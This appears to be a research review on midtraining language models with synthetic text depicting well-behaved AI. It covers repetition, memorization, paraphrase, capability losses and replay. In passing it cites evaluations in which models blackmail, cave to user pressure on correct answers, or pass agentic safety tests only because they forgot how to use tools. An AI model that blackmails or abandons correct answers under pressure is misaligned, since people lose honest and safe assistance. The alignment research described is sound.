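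A model can also learn what an AI should do well before it acts that way. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing positive traits of Gemini. Their early models became better at naming the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. Baines and colleagues found that contrary examples barely changed how well a model answered questions about the charter, even though they reversed its choices. A developer who added text only until a model could recite its principles might therefore stop too soon. Recall is still some guide to behavior, since among Kutasov and colleagues' models, those that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less.

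Tokens may not be the right unit for measuring how much text is needed. Tice and colleagues wrote roughly two million tokens for each of 2,671 scenarios, and adding a modest number of new scenarios might help more than writing ten times as many documents on the same ones. However, if the corpus has a fixed weight in the training mix, each new scenario leaves less text for the others. If each lesson needs a minimum amount of text, a corpus that covers too many lessons could fail to teach any of them well. No experiment on AI text has varied the number of scenarios and the number of documents per scenario separately.

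Adding more text can backfire if the text is too uniform. The Google DeepMind researchers tried to teach Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was vague. Each training example was reasonable, but because they all followed the same pattern, the model learned to ask for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Those examples were conversations, but the researchers warn that documents can cause the same problem. If nearly every document presents a situation that calls for a trait and then shows the trait, the model can learn to display it everywhere. A corpus about AI systems that report wrongdoing, for instance, may also need stories in which there is nothing to report.

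Measuring how the effect of late training varies with the amount of text would be fairly cheap. A developer could take the finished, unfiltered model from Tice and colleagues' experiment and add 5 million, 50 million or 500 million tokens, with each smaller set a random sample of the next. Each amount would be tested at weights of 5% and 50%, followed by the same post-training. These six runs would use about 36 billion training tokens in total, including post-training. If costs scale with tokens, repeating all six with three seeds each would cost roughly $7,000 in total at the price Tice and colleagues assume, a fifth of the cost of training one model from scratch.

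## What repeating the same text costs

The smallest corpus that improved Claude's behaviour in Anthropic's experiments held 14 million tokens of stories. To make up 1% of a 50-billion-token midtraining stage, a corpus of that size would have to fill 500 million tokens, so the model would train on each story about 36 times. A single pass would make the stories only 0.028% of the midtraining tokens. At 1% of a 500-billion-token pretraining run, the model would train on each story about 357 times.

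### What a repeated token is worth

Most estimates of the value of repeated text start from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, by Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023). They trained more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters, repeated whole datasets for up to 1,500 epochs, and measured the loss on held-out text from the same source. Training for up to four passes over the same text gave almost the same loss as training on an equal amount of new text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained four times on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion.

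To describe what happens after that, they assume that each pass is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. If that fraction is δ, then U unique tokens repeated R times after the first pass are worth

D′ = U × [1 + (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² + … + (1 − δ)^R]

where D′ is the effective data, the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful. R is the number of epochs minus one. They then replace the sum with a smoother approximation:

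D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here R* equals (1 − δ)/δ. A fit to 182 of their runs gave an R* of about 15.4, which means that each pass is worth about 6% less than the last. However often the model sees the corpus, D′ can never exceed 16.4 times U. For the 14-million-token corpus, the formula gives these values:

| Passes | Tokens the model trains on | Effective tokens | Value per token, relative to fresh text |
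|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 million | 14 million | 100% |
| 4 | 56 million | 52 million | 93% |
| 16 | 224 million | 148 million | 66% |
| 36 | 504 million | 207 million | 41% |
| 357 | 5 billion | 229 million | 5% |

The 36th pass through the text adds about a tenth as much as the first. Going from 36 passes to 357 uses ten times as many tokens but raises the effective amount of text by only 11%.

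The constant is quite uncertain, though. Muennighoff and colleagues also fitted the original sum without the approximation, and it matched their runs slightly better. In that fit, each pass is worth only about 1% less than the last, so 36 passes would be worth about 30 fresh ones and 357 would be worth about 94. Their formula also discounts parameters beyond what the model's data can use. When they left out that discount, R* dropped to about 3 and the fit became somewhat worse. The value of each further pass falls in all of these versions, but at different rates.

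Another limitation is that the formula allows the loss to level off but never to rise. In some of the actual runs, including one with 44 epochs, the loss began to rise midway through training. The formula also describes models trained only on the repeated data, whereas a model trained on the stories at 1% would see fresh text the other 99% of the time.

### When a small subset harms the whole model

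Repeating a small part of the data can make a model worse at predicting everything else. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In their main experiments, 90% of the tokens were unique and 10% came from a small subset that they repeated. Repeating 0.1% of the data about 100 times did the most damage to a model of 800 million parameters, raising its loss on ordinary text nearly to that of a model half its size. Repeating a larger subset a few times, or a tiny subset thousands of times, did little damage.

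Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the damage peaks when the repeated subset is just small enough to memorize, but memorizing it takes up much of the model's capacity. Memorizing a tiny subset takes up little capacity, and a model that sees a large subset only a few times does not memorize it. Their results support this explanation, since the damage was greatest roughly when the training loss on the repeated text approached zero.

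Repetition most hurt copying, the ability to continue a passage that has already appeared in the prompt. With 3% of tokens repeated, the worst number of passes hurt general performance no more than removing 15% of the model's parameters would, but it reduced copying to the level of a model a third of the size. Positive AI text at a weight of 1% would presumably hurt general performance less.

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, updated the experiment with models of 34 million to 344 million parameters, training the larger ones for longer. They again gave 10% of the tokens to repeated documents. The largest model did worst when it saw about 4.5 million tokens roughly 155 times. Its loss then matched that of a model trained without repetition on 67% of the compute. Across their comparisons, the peak loss was only 1.0% to 4.2% above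 the loss without repetition, but at this stage of training even a small improvement in loss takes a lot of compute. The 67% figure depends on a curve fitted to six runs, so it is less certain than the existence of the peak. The same kind of peak appeared in linear regression with duplicated examples, which suggests that it is not specific to language models.

For a model with N parameters, they estimate the most damaging number of passes as

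R_peak ≈ 2.31 × 10¹⁰ × N^(−0.96)

Taken literally, the formula gives about 8 passes for a model with 6.9 billion parameters and less than one pass for models above roughly 60 billion, which is impossible. Chudnovsky and colleagues warn against treating it as an exact prediction for very large models. A companion formula for the size of the repeated subset implies that 14 million tokens would do the most harm to a model with about 700 million parameters. A much larger model might memorize the stories with little harm to its other abilities, but the developer wants it to learn something from them beyond their wording.

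### A scarce source inside a larger mix

Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied how well a model learns a small source when the rest of the mix is fresh. They trained more than 2,000 models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. The small sources included German, French and Swahili web pages, mathematics, scientific papers and Wikipedia. They measured loss on held-out text from the small source.

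Let T be the total number of training tokens, U the unique tokens in the small source, w its weight and r = wT/U the number of passes. Their formula first works out what the repeated tokens are worth, in the same way as Muennighoff and colleagues did:

D_source = U × [1 + r₁ × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁))]

It then adds the general text, which never repeats:

D_eff = (1 − w) × T + τ × D_source

Finally, it converts the effective data into a loss:

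loss = E + A / D_eff^α + γ × w

The constant r₁ sets how quickly repeated tokens lose their value, and τ is the value of a token from the small source relative to a token of general text. E is the lowest loss the model could reach, A and α describe how additional data reduces the loss, and γ is a penalty on the source's weight. Once D_source has levelled off, a higher weight only displaces general text and increases the penalty, so the predicted loss rises.

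To cover models of different sizes, Sedova and colleagues replace A with B × N^δ and add a term C / N^β. The added term lowers the predicted loss for larger models, while the factor N^δ raises it more for them when effective data is scarce. Both effects match the experiments, where larger models overfitted sooner but still reached lower losses.

The best number of passes rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20, well above the usual limit of about four for a single repeated dataset. The general text appears to keep the model from overfitting the small source. When Sedova and colleagues used two small sources at once, the best number reached about 30 for the smallest sets. A wide range of counts gave nearly the same loss. By these results, 36 passes over a story corpus would be at or beyond the upper end of the useful range, and 357 would be far outside it.

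The best weight changed much more than the best number of passes. For 50 million tokens of German, the best weight was 9.5% for the 101-million-parameter model and 1.9% for the 539-million-parameter model. The smaller model trained on about 10 billion tokens and the larger on about 54 billion, so both weights amount to roughly 20 passes. Copying the smaller model's weight to the larger model's run would have repeated the German text about 100 times.

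Using the formula's recommended weight wasted a median of 26% of the training tokens compared with the best weight in hindsight, while a formula that ignored repetition wasted 88%. But when the researchers fitted the size-dependent version to smaller models and applied it to the largest, it wasted 58% on German and 24% on mathematics. Even the largest model had less than a billion parameters, so the formula is at best a rough guide for a model ten or a hundred times larger.

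### Whether larger models should repeat less

In Sedova and colleagues' experiments, larger models did best with fewer passes than smaller models trained on the same number of tokens. But developers usually train larger models on more data. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) therefore kept tokens per parameter constant, at more than 100, and found that the best number of passes rose slightly with model size.

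The best number of passes depended much more on the kind of text than on the amount of unique text. Mathematics did best with five or six passes, code with four or five, and Wikipedia and medical text with three or four. Varying the amount of unique text from 2.5% to 10% of the training run made almost no difference. The lowest loss the model could reach on a source predicted the best number of passes much better, with a correlation of −0.94.

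Li, Gu and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which, as the passes add up, error from unlearned patterns shrinks and error from fitting random details grows. Predictable text has fewer random details, so it can be repeated more times before the second kind of error outweighs the first. By this argument, stories written by a language model would allow more passes, since they are probably quite predictable. But if they are predictable because they share a template, extra passes would mainly teach the template.

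The loss on the repeated source also started to rise after fewer passes when the learning rate began to decay earlier in the run. Li, Gu and colleagues suggest that a model fits repeated examples more closely when the learning rate is low. If so, repeating a story corpus many times during annealing is more likely to cause memorization than spreading the same passes over a period with a higher rate.

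Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, found the opposite trend with model size. They repeated 100 million tokens from a single source that always made up 80% of the training mix, so more passes also meant more general text and a longer run. For a given number of passes, models of every size trained on the same number of tokens. On text derived from Wikipedia, the best number of passes they tested fell from 48 at 35 million parameters to 32 at 50 million and 24 at 80 million.

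Their simplest formula for this pattern is

loss = A_N + B / √r + P × (N / N₅₀) × r

where A_N is a constant for each model size, B and P are fitted constants, and N₅₀ is the size of their 50-million-parameter model. The second term is the benefit of further training, and the third is the harm from repetition, which increases with model size. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best number of passes:

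r_best = (B × N₅₀ / (2 × P × N))^(2/3)

A model ten times as large would therefore do best with about 22% as many passes. Fitted to models of up to 80 million parameters, the formula predicted that a model of 200 million parameters would do best with 9.7 passes over medical papers and 11.4 over legal cases. The best measured counts were 11 and 12. But for a model of 520 million parameters trained on a collection of mathematics and code, the formula predicted 4 passes, and 8 worked better.

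The table compares the five designs. The last column gives the number of passes that did the most damage for Hernandez and Chudnovsky, who measured loss on general text, and the number that worked best for the others, who measured loss on the repeated source.

| Experiments | Weight of the repeated source | Training length for larger models | Number of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and colleagues | Mostly 10% | The same | Most damaging at about 100 for 800 million parameters, and fewer for larger models |
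| Chudnovsky and colleagues | 10% | Longer | Most damaging at about 1,400 for 34 million parameters and 155 for 344 million |
| Sedova and colleagues | Varied | Longer, but compared at equal length | Best at up to 15–20, and fewer for larger models |
| Li, Gu and colleagues | 2.5% to 70% | Longer, in proportion to size | Best at 3–6, and slightly more for larger models |
| Wang and Kanamori | 80% | The same for a given number of passes | Best at 24–48 for the smallest models on Wikipedia, and fewer for larger models |

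The opposite trends in the last two rows probably come from differences in training length. A larger model trained on no more fresh text than a smaller one has more spare capacity to memorize the repeated part. If the fresh text grows with the model, this disadvantage shrinks or disappears. A developer who uses a repetition limit from one of these papers should therefore check how many tokens per parameter the paper's models were trained on.

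### How small trials mislead

A trial run can give a corpus the same weight as the full run but repeat it far fewer times. Suppose the developer tests the story corpus in a 5-billion-token trial before a 50-billion-token midtraining stage. At a weight of 1%, the trial goes through the corpus 3.6 times and the full stage goes through it 36 times, so the trial would show almost none of the harm from repetition. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues argue in *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) that this mismatch makes predictions from small mixture experiments fail at full scale.

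The remedy is to shrink the corpus along with the trial. With 1.4 million tokens of stories instead of 14 million, the trial would also make 36 passes. Zhou and colleagues report that matching the number of passes corrects the predictions across different model sizes, datasets and numbers of sources. But with positive AI text, the smaller corpus would contain only a tenth of the stories, so the trial might underestimate how well the model generalizes from the full set.

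Results from a small model can also mislead about a larger one, even when both make the same number of passes. On the mathematics and code collection, Wang and Kanamori's model of 50 million parameters did better with 16 passes than with 8. At 520 million parameters, 8 passes gave a loss 0.52 nats lower than 16 while using half as many training tokens. A nat is the natural-logarithm unit of loss, and this difference means the better model gave the correct token about 1.7 times the probability on average. The run with 8 passes did better in all 12 pairs.

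Wang and Kanamori therefore recommend using small models only to draw up a shortlist. They trained models with 35, 50 and 80 million parameters and measured how far the loss for each number of passes was above the lowest loss at that model size. For each number of passes, they then fitted a line to these gaps against the logarithm of model size, and kept the three counts with the smallest predicted gaps for the larger model. On medical papers and legal cases, the shortlist included the best of the seven original counts at both 200 and 520 million parameters. Reusing the best count from the 80-million-parameter model would have raised the largest model's loss by 0.85 nats on medical papers and 2.49 nats on legal cases.

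### Low loss and good dispositions

All of these laws predict loss. Loss on held-out stories measures how well the model predicts the next token of another story from the same source, including its names, style and plot. None of the laws measures a disposition, but a developer who uses positive AI text cares about what the assistant does later.

The number of passes that gives the lowest loss on new stories may be too low or too high to produce the best behaviour. A model that had overfitted the stories might predict new ones poorly but still predict that an AI will admit its mistakes. A model could also learn to predict new stories very well as a genre of fiction, without any change in its own answers.

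The experiments on AI text do little to settle this. Minder and colleagues repeated their reflections in one model, and Baines and colleagues may have repeated charter text at their largest doses, but neither team compared many passes over a small corpus with one pass over a corpus that many times larger. That comparison would take little compute late in training and would be more useful to a developer than another law for mathematics.

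### Memorization and paraphrase

A model has memorized a text to the extent that it predicts that text better than similar text it has not seen. Wang and Kanamori measured something close to this in their Wikipedia experiment by comparing the loss on clean held-out passages with the loss on passages that overlapped heavily with the training text. For the 35-million-parameter model, the gap grew from 0.126 nats after one pass to 0.553 after 48. This means the probability it assigned per token was about 13% higher on the overlapping text after one pass, and about 74% higher after 48.

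Some gap would have existed anyway, because the overlapping passages were slightly easier. A 50-million-parameter model that never saw the Wikipedia text still had a gap of 0.074 nats. The loss on clean passages also fell at first, so the models learned something general from the early passes while memorization was already growing. Wang and Kanamori do not claim that memorization caused the later rise in loss.

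Repeating a story corpus can teach the model to rely on the wording of particular stories. If a story opens on a foggy harbour and ends with the ship's AI admitting that it misread a radar log, then after enough passes the model can predict the admission word for word from the opening sentences alone. This memorization helps only when a prompt contains those sentences, and a user's request almost never will.

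Now suppose the developer has fifty versions of the story, set in a hospital, a bank, a greenhouse and so on, each with different wording. The fog no longer predicts the ending. In every version, an AI makes a mistake that nobody else notices and then admits it, so training strengthens the link between the unnoticed mistake and the admission. A real task can present the same situation without any of the original words. This is the main argument for varying the text, and it is strongest when the versions differ in setting and structure as well as vocabulary.

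The results of Tice and colleagues fit this account, since their models saw many differently worded documents on each scenario and improved on the held-out questions. But Tice and colleagues did not train a model on exact repeats for comparison. For ordinary web text, Sedova and colleagues cite Maini and colleagues (2024), who found that rephrasing pages is a workable alternative to repeating them.

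Paraphrasing also has limits. Li, Gu and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which semantic duplicates, texts with the same meaning in different words, could also cause overfitting. Chudnovsky and colleagues cite the same study as finding that semantic duplication depends on scale, probably because a more capable model recognizes the shared meaning more easily and so learns less from another rewording. A large model might learn only as much from fifty versions of a story as from a few distinct stories, even if every version is informative to a small model.

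### Repeated patterns in documents that are all different

A corpus can be very repetitive without containing any document twice. If the 14 million tokens were split into 2,500-token stories, there would be 5,600 stories. A plot device that appeared in a fifth of them would occur 1,120 times in one pass and about 40,000 times in 36 passes. Standard deduplication tools would not flag this repetition, because no two stories would share much wording.

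Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers ran into a problem with repetition when they trained Gemini 3 Flash on synthetic text about its own good traits. In many of their early documents, a character criticized Gemini for some action and then suddenly realized the action had been right. Each document made sense by itself, but the researchers think the pattern sent a confused signal, because much of the training text consisted of complaints about the behaviour the model was supposed to learn.

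They built a procedure for finding such patterns before training. First, a language model scans several batches of examples and lists the recurring structures, phrases and behaviours in each. The next step merges duplicates across these lists and keeps only the patterns that turned up in more than one scan. For each remaining pattern, a language model then checks a larger sample of the data and counts the matches, once with a loose definition and once with a strict one. The output is a list of patterns with an estimate of how common each is.

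Two patterns each appeared in more than 20% of the researchers' chat examples. In one, the answer opened by validating the user's emotions. In the other, the first sentence directly agreed with or rejected the user's premise. The researchers removed the examples containing one pattern or the other and trained again. Emotionally validating openings fell from 26% of the model's answers to 20%, and direct openings fell from 52% to 41%.

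Both patterns therefore remained common after the researchers removed the examples containing them, perhaps because the model also learned them from its other training data. The researchers had studied emotional validation because they suspected it made the model more likely to confirm a user's delusions, but removing the examples containing it made no clear difference on the test for this. So a model can learn a structural habit from its data without any change in the safety score a developer is watching, and counting patterns in the data can reveal problems that the evaluation misses.

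The researchers suspect that documents carry over fewer such formatting habits than example conversations do. But they found midtraining hard to get right: attempts failed for weeks and often reduced general capability. They later used a more structured process, deciding before writing each document which trait it should show, what Gemini would do to show it, and how the reader would learn why the action reflected the trait. A language model then criticized the draft for unnatural writing and weak examples, and ideally rewrote it from scratch. The researchers did not test these changes separately, so they cannot tell which ones mattered.

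The researchers tested how well their models could name the desired traits by asking open questions such as "What are three important values?" Another model scored each point in the answer from 0 to 2 for how well it matched the list of traits. Midtraining raised these scores much more than chat training alone, and in the early models the scores rose before behaviour improved. This may be because an answer about values resembles the text of the documents, while acting on those values in a conversation requires the model to apply them unprompted.

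Further repetition could therefore keep improving the model's list of values after its behavior had stopped changing. The researchers found conversations of several turns more informative. Some failures, such as giving up a correct answer when the user objects, cannot appear in a single exchange. In one test, an auditor model had five turns to make Gemini violate a given trait, and before each turn it could raise or lower the pressure or change its approach.

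### Repeating, paraphrasing or writing more

The table compares three ways to fill 500 million tokens of midtraining, starting from 14 million tokens of stories. The costs use the price Tice and colleagues paid, about $500 per billion tokens. The effective amounts use Muennighoff and colleagues' formula with an R* of 15.4.

| Method | Unique tokens | Passes | Cost of extra text | Effective tokens |
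|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the original stories | 14 million | 36 | $0 | 207 million |
| Write eight more versions of each story | 126 million | 4 | $56 | 207 million to 470 million |
| Write enough new stories for a single pass | 500 million | 1 | $243 | 500 million |

How much paraphrasing helps depends on how much the versions have in common. Training on a new version may help no more than repeating the original, or as much as training on a new story.

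At these prices, saving money is rarely a good reason to repeat a corpus dozens of times. The Google DeepMind researchers advise developers on a limited budget to reserve the best and most expensive model for critiquing and rewriting, because these steps can greatly improve even a poor draft.

A developer could also get more text by relaxing the quality filter. Sedova and colleagues tried this with web pages and models of about 100 million parameters. After 30 billion training tokens, the lowest loss was 2.80 for models trained on the top 1% of pages, which contained only 26 million tokens, and 2.33 for models trained on a larger set from the next 9%. When the researchers made the sets equal in size, the higher-quality pages gave a lower loss, so the lower-quality set's advantage came from having more distinct text.

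Quality may matter more for positive AI text than for ordinary web text. A mediocre web page does little harm, but a story in which an AI behaves well for a bad reason could teach the wrong lesson. Kutasov and colleagues also found large gains from better reasoning and careful rewriting in their work with chat transcripts. A sensible compromise is to relax standards of style before standards of judgement, and to accept a plainly written story if it adds a situation the corpus lacks.

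If no more good text is available, the developer can train on fewer tokens of it in total. Four passes over 14 million tokens come to 56 million, which is 0.11% of a 50-billion-token stage but half of a 112-million-token stage. Tice and colleagues' results with continued pretraining suggest that a concentrated stage can work, though their corpus was much larger and they did not repeat it.

The developer can also check for memorization during training by keeping a few hundred stories out of the corpus. If the loss keeps falling on the training stories but not on the held-out ones, the model is mostly learning the wording from further passes. The held-out stories should use different scenarios from the training stories, because a paraphrase of a training story would hide the memorization.

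## Effects on general capability

Adding positive AI text can make a model less capable. In the models that Tice and colleagues trained from scratch, the average score on seven benchmarks fell from 0.49 to 0.45 when the text was included throughout training, and to 0.47 when it was included only in midtraining or only in continued pretraining. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers saw severe capability losses when they first tried midtraining Gemini 3 Flash, though later models mostly kept their scores.

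### Displacement, narrowing and overwriting

The simplest way upsampling positive AI text can reduce capability is by displacing other data. If a run has a fixed length, every token of positive AI text replaces a token of other text, and the model doesn't learn what it would have learned from the text that was replaced.

Narrowing happens when the last part of training is much less varied than the tasks the model will face. The model still has its old skills but uses them less readily, because it has adapted to the style, format and subject of the recent text. In overwriting, the updates that fit the new text change parameters that an earlier skill relied on, and the skill itself gets worse.

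Narrowing and overwriting can produce the same drop on a benchmark, but narrowing should be much easier to reverse. A post on the forum LessWrong, *why does off model sft degrade capabilities*, argues that the drop after supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers is mostly narrowing. Qwen models trained on answers from a Llama model stopped laying out their reasoning in their usual way and did worse. The post attributes most of the loss to this change of format, partly because some training on the model's own answers restored the lost capability, but it describes each of its five pieces of evidence as weak by itself. A developer whose scores fall after midtraining could train the model on a little ordinary data and see whether the scores recover before concluding that it has lost anything permanently.

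### What 1% of the tokens is worth

The cost of displacement can be estimated with the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022. It predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters, N, and its number of training tokens, D:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

The original fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, the last term is about 0.212 nats. If a small share f of the tokens goes to text that teaches the model nothing general, the loss rises by approximately

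β × f × B / D^β

For f = 1%, the loss increases by 0.28 × 0.01 × 0.212, or about 0.0006 nats, on a total of about 2.09. Stopping the run 1% early would increase it by the same amount.

| Share of all training tokens given up | Predicted rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0006 |
| 5% | 0.003 |
| 10% | 0.006 |
| 50% | 0.045 |

The constants come from other models and data, so these numbers are only rough estimates. They probably overstate the loss of general capability in one respect, since a model also learns grammar, vocabulary and some facts from a synthetic news article about an AI.

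But the formula treats all tokens as equally useful, and midtraining data is usually better than average. If each midtraining token were as useful as ten ordinary ones, 500 million tokens of positive text in midtraining would displace the equivalent of 5 billion ordinary tokens, and loss would again rise by about 0.0006 nats. The effect also depends on what the developer removes. The smallest source in Olmo 3's midtraining mix had a weight of only 0.16%, so removing a few small sources to make room for 1% of positive text could eliminate most of the training for a particular skill, and cutting general web text instead is safer.

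Displacement can hardly explain the benchmark results from Tice and colleagues, because the synthetic documents were added to the natural text and replaced none of it. Even if they had replaced web text, a rise of 0.0006 nats would be far too small to account for a four-point fall.

### Seven benchmarks after post-training

Tice and colleagues tested the models after post-training, with settings chosen to suit the group as a whole and kept the same for every model. The scores are fractions of the maximum.

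| Benchmark | What it tests | No added text | Throughout | Midtraining only | Continued pretraining only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic and professional knowledge | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| ARC Easy | School science | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics word problems | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
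| PopQA | Recall of facts | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| CUTE | Handling individual letters | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Average | | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The effects varied widely between benchmarks. When the positive AI text was included throughout training, scores on ARC Easy and PIQA each fell by 11 points. Together, these drops account for about two thirds of the total loss. On PIQA, where guessing between the two options scores 0.50, the model lost most of its margin over guessing, which shrank from 16 points to 5.

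Tice and colleagues describe scores on MMLU, the broadest test of knowledge, as largely consistent. That is fair for the model trained on positive AI text throughout, which lost 2 points, but the two models given the text only late in training each lost 6. Late placement still had the better average score across benchmarks.

ARC Easy and PIQA have roughly 2,000 questions each and MMLU has many more, so the choice of questions alone is unlikely to produce gaps this large, but differences between training runs might. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so they cannot measure how much these scores vary between runs on the same data.

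The paper offers two possible reasons for the losses. One is that the documents appeared in a different order in the runs that included the added text throughout training. This cannot explain the losses in the runs that added the text only late in training, because those runs started from the same pretrained checkpoint as the baseline. The other possible reason is that the developers of DCLM, the web corpus, tuned it for high scores on MMLU, ARC Easy, GSM8K and PIQA, so almost any addition would make the mix worse for those tests. Nearly all the losses are on those four tests, which fits this explanation. But filtering changed the corpus far more than adding text did, and it lowered scores by only about one point on average.

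The other models in the same experiment are a useful check:

| Data and added text | Placement | MMLU | ARC Easy | GSM8K | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered, none | – | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Filtered, positive | Throughout | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Filtered, positive | Midtraining | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Filtered, positive | Continued pretraining | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
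| Unfiltered, misaligned | Throughout | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Unfiltered, misaligned | Midtraining | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Unfiltered, misaligned | Continued pretraining | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.63 |

On unfiltered data, stories about misbehaving AI systems lowered PIQA by almost the same amount as positive text did at each placement, so the good behaviour in the positive documents did not cause the fall. When the same positive text was added throughout training on filtered data, PIQA and ARC Easy did not fall, but GSM8K dropped by 11 points. MMLU fell only when positive text was added late to unfiltered data.

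Scores fell on different benchmarks in different comparisons, which looks more like variation between runs than damage to a particular skill, although variation may not explain all of the decline. Of the nine models with added text, six had a lower average than the baseline trained on the same natural data, three matched it, and none exceeded it. These comparisons share two baselines, so a baseline that scored high by chance could have made several models look worse at once. The results are consistent with a real drop of a point or two, and the four-point figure is not a reliable forecast for another run.

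Repeating continued pretraining and post-training with several seeds would show whether the 6-point fall in MMLU is real, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per model. The answer matters because continued pretraining otherwise looks like one of the best placements.

The models were also weak by current standards. The baseline scored 0.35 on GSM8K, while OLMo 3's 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.86 in the same evaluation. A stronger model has more advanced skills that it could lose, and this experiment cannot show whether it would keep them.

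### Regressions in Gemini 3 Flash

Google DeepMind's researchers used a much stronger model and concentrated their synthetic documents in a separate training stage, which is more likely to narrow a model's abilities or overwrite what it has learned. Their early attempts often severely reduced the model's capabilities.

Their later models did much better. The researchers tested them on SWE-Bench, which measures how well a model fixes problems in real software, and compared their chat answers side by side with those of a model trained on no synthetic data. A score near 50% in those comparisons means the two models are about equally good. Results on both were mostly flat, which the researchers take as a sign of no significant degradation.

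For midtraining, they recommend starting from a pretrained checkpoint rather than a post-trained one. Training a post-trained model on documents can remove the chat skills it learned during fine-tuning, whereas a pretrained model learns those skills after midtraining. Starting from a post-trained model also made the safety tests hard to interpret. Some of these tests give the model tools it could misuse, and a model can pass either by refusing to make a harmful tool call or because it has forgotten how to call tools.

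If midtraining makes a model worse at using tools, its misalignment rate on any agentic evaluation may fall because it can no longer carry out the bad action. Testing the model on harmless tasks that use the same tools would reveal this.

Some developers have only a finished assistant to work with. For such cases, Baines and colleagues tried grafting, which means midtraining a base model and adding the resulting change in its parameters to the public, instruction-tuned version. When they did this with documents about their fictional programming language, a grafted model of 31 billion parameters at first solved none of the test problems written for that language. It needed fine-tuning on worked solutions before reinforcement learning could improve it further. Grafting can avoid training an assistant directly on documents, but what the model learned may not carry over in a usable form.

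For fine-tuning, the Google DeepMind researchers instead recommend mixing synthetic conversations with the ordinary chat data used to train the starting checkpoint. If every example is designed to display a good trait, many kinds of everyday request never appear. Fine-tuning on synthetic conversations alone, after ordinary fine-tuning had finished, was much more likely to make the model's behaviour collapse in strange ways.

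The fine-tuning advice rests on a comparison between these two approaches. Most of the midtraining advice has weaker support because the researchers did not test their changes separately. For example, they suspect it helped to write the documents from a fuller description of Gemini's traits, which explained how to trade the traits off and when not to follow them. A short list of traits had led to documents that forced a trait into situations where it didn't belong.

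### How replay protects earlier skills

Replay is the usual defence against overwriting. If a share ρ of the tokens in a late stage is general text and the rest is new text, training reduces

ρ × loss on general text + (1 − ρ) × loss on new text

An update that helps with the new text but does a lot of damage elsewhere now raises part of this total, so later updates counteract it. According to the analysis in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026), replay shifts the point at which training converges.

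A toy example with one parameter shows the trade-off. Suppose the old and new text each have their own best value for the parameter, and the loss on each grows with the square of the distance from that value, at the same rate. If a fraction ρ of the training data is replay, the parameter settles between the two values. Training then causes (1 − ρ)² as much forgetting as it would without replay, and loses ρ² of the possible learning from the new text. With 10% replay, 81% of the forgetting remains and only 1% of the learning is lost. With 50%, both figures are 25%. Real models have billions of parameters and can often fit both kinds of text better than this, but for them too, small amounts of replay reduce learning from the new text only slightly.

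### Choosing the share of replay

*Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) compares three shares of replay. For a model with 6 billion parameters, the final loss, averaged over three tasks, was 1.47 without replay, 1.08 with 25% and 0.97 with 50%. The first 25% reduced the loss over three times as much as the second. For a model with one billion parameters, the average loss also fell, but the loss on one task rose from 2.00 without replay to 2.22 with 25% and 2.33 with 50%.

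Other experiments favour less replay. *EvoLM* (2025) describes continued pretraining of a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, after 160 billion tokens of pretraining. Replaying 1.6 billion tokens was too little and 16 billion was too much, and the paper recommends "around 5%". That figure is easy to misapply, because 5% of the 50-billion-token stage would be 2.5 billion tokens, while 5% of the original pretraining data would be 8 billion, or 16% of the later stage. Both lie between the two amounts that did worse.

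A replay share of 10% may still leave considerable forgetting. In *Replay on Demand* (2026), continued pretraining on legal text with a fixed 10% replay share lowered the model's scores on tests of its earlier abilities by 6.7 points. A method that does not fix the share in advance reduced this loss to 4.9 points for the same amount of learning about law. Under fixed replay, the categories of knowledge most vulnerable to forgetting also still lost the most, so an acceptable average could hide a serious loss in one area.

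Replay can also help the model learn the new material. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) kept the total number of training steps constant and varied the share of general text in the second stage. Some replay lowered the loss on the target data in all three domains tested. To do as well without replay, the model would have needed 1.87 times as much instruction data, 1.49 times as much mathematics data, or 1.09 times as much code. Code tolerated the least replay, perhaps because the general corpus had excluded it. Positive AI text is mostly ordinary prose, so it may behave more like the instruction data, but nobody has measured this.

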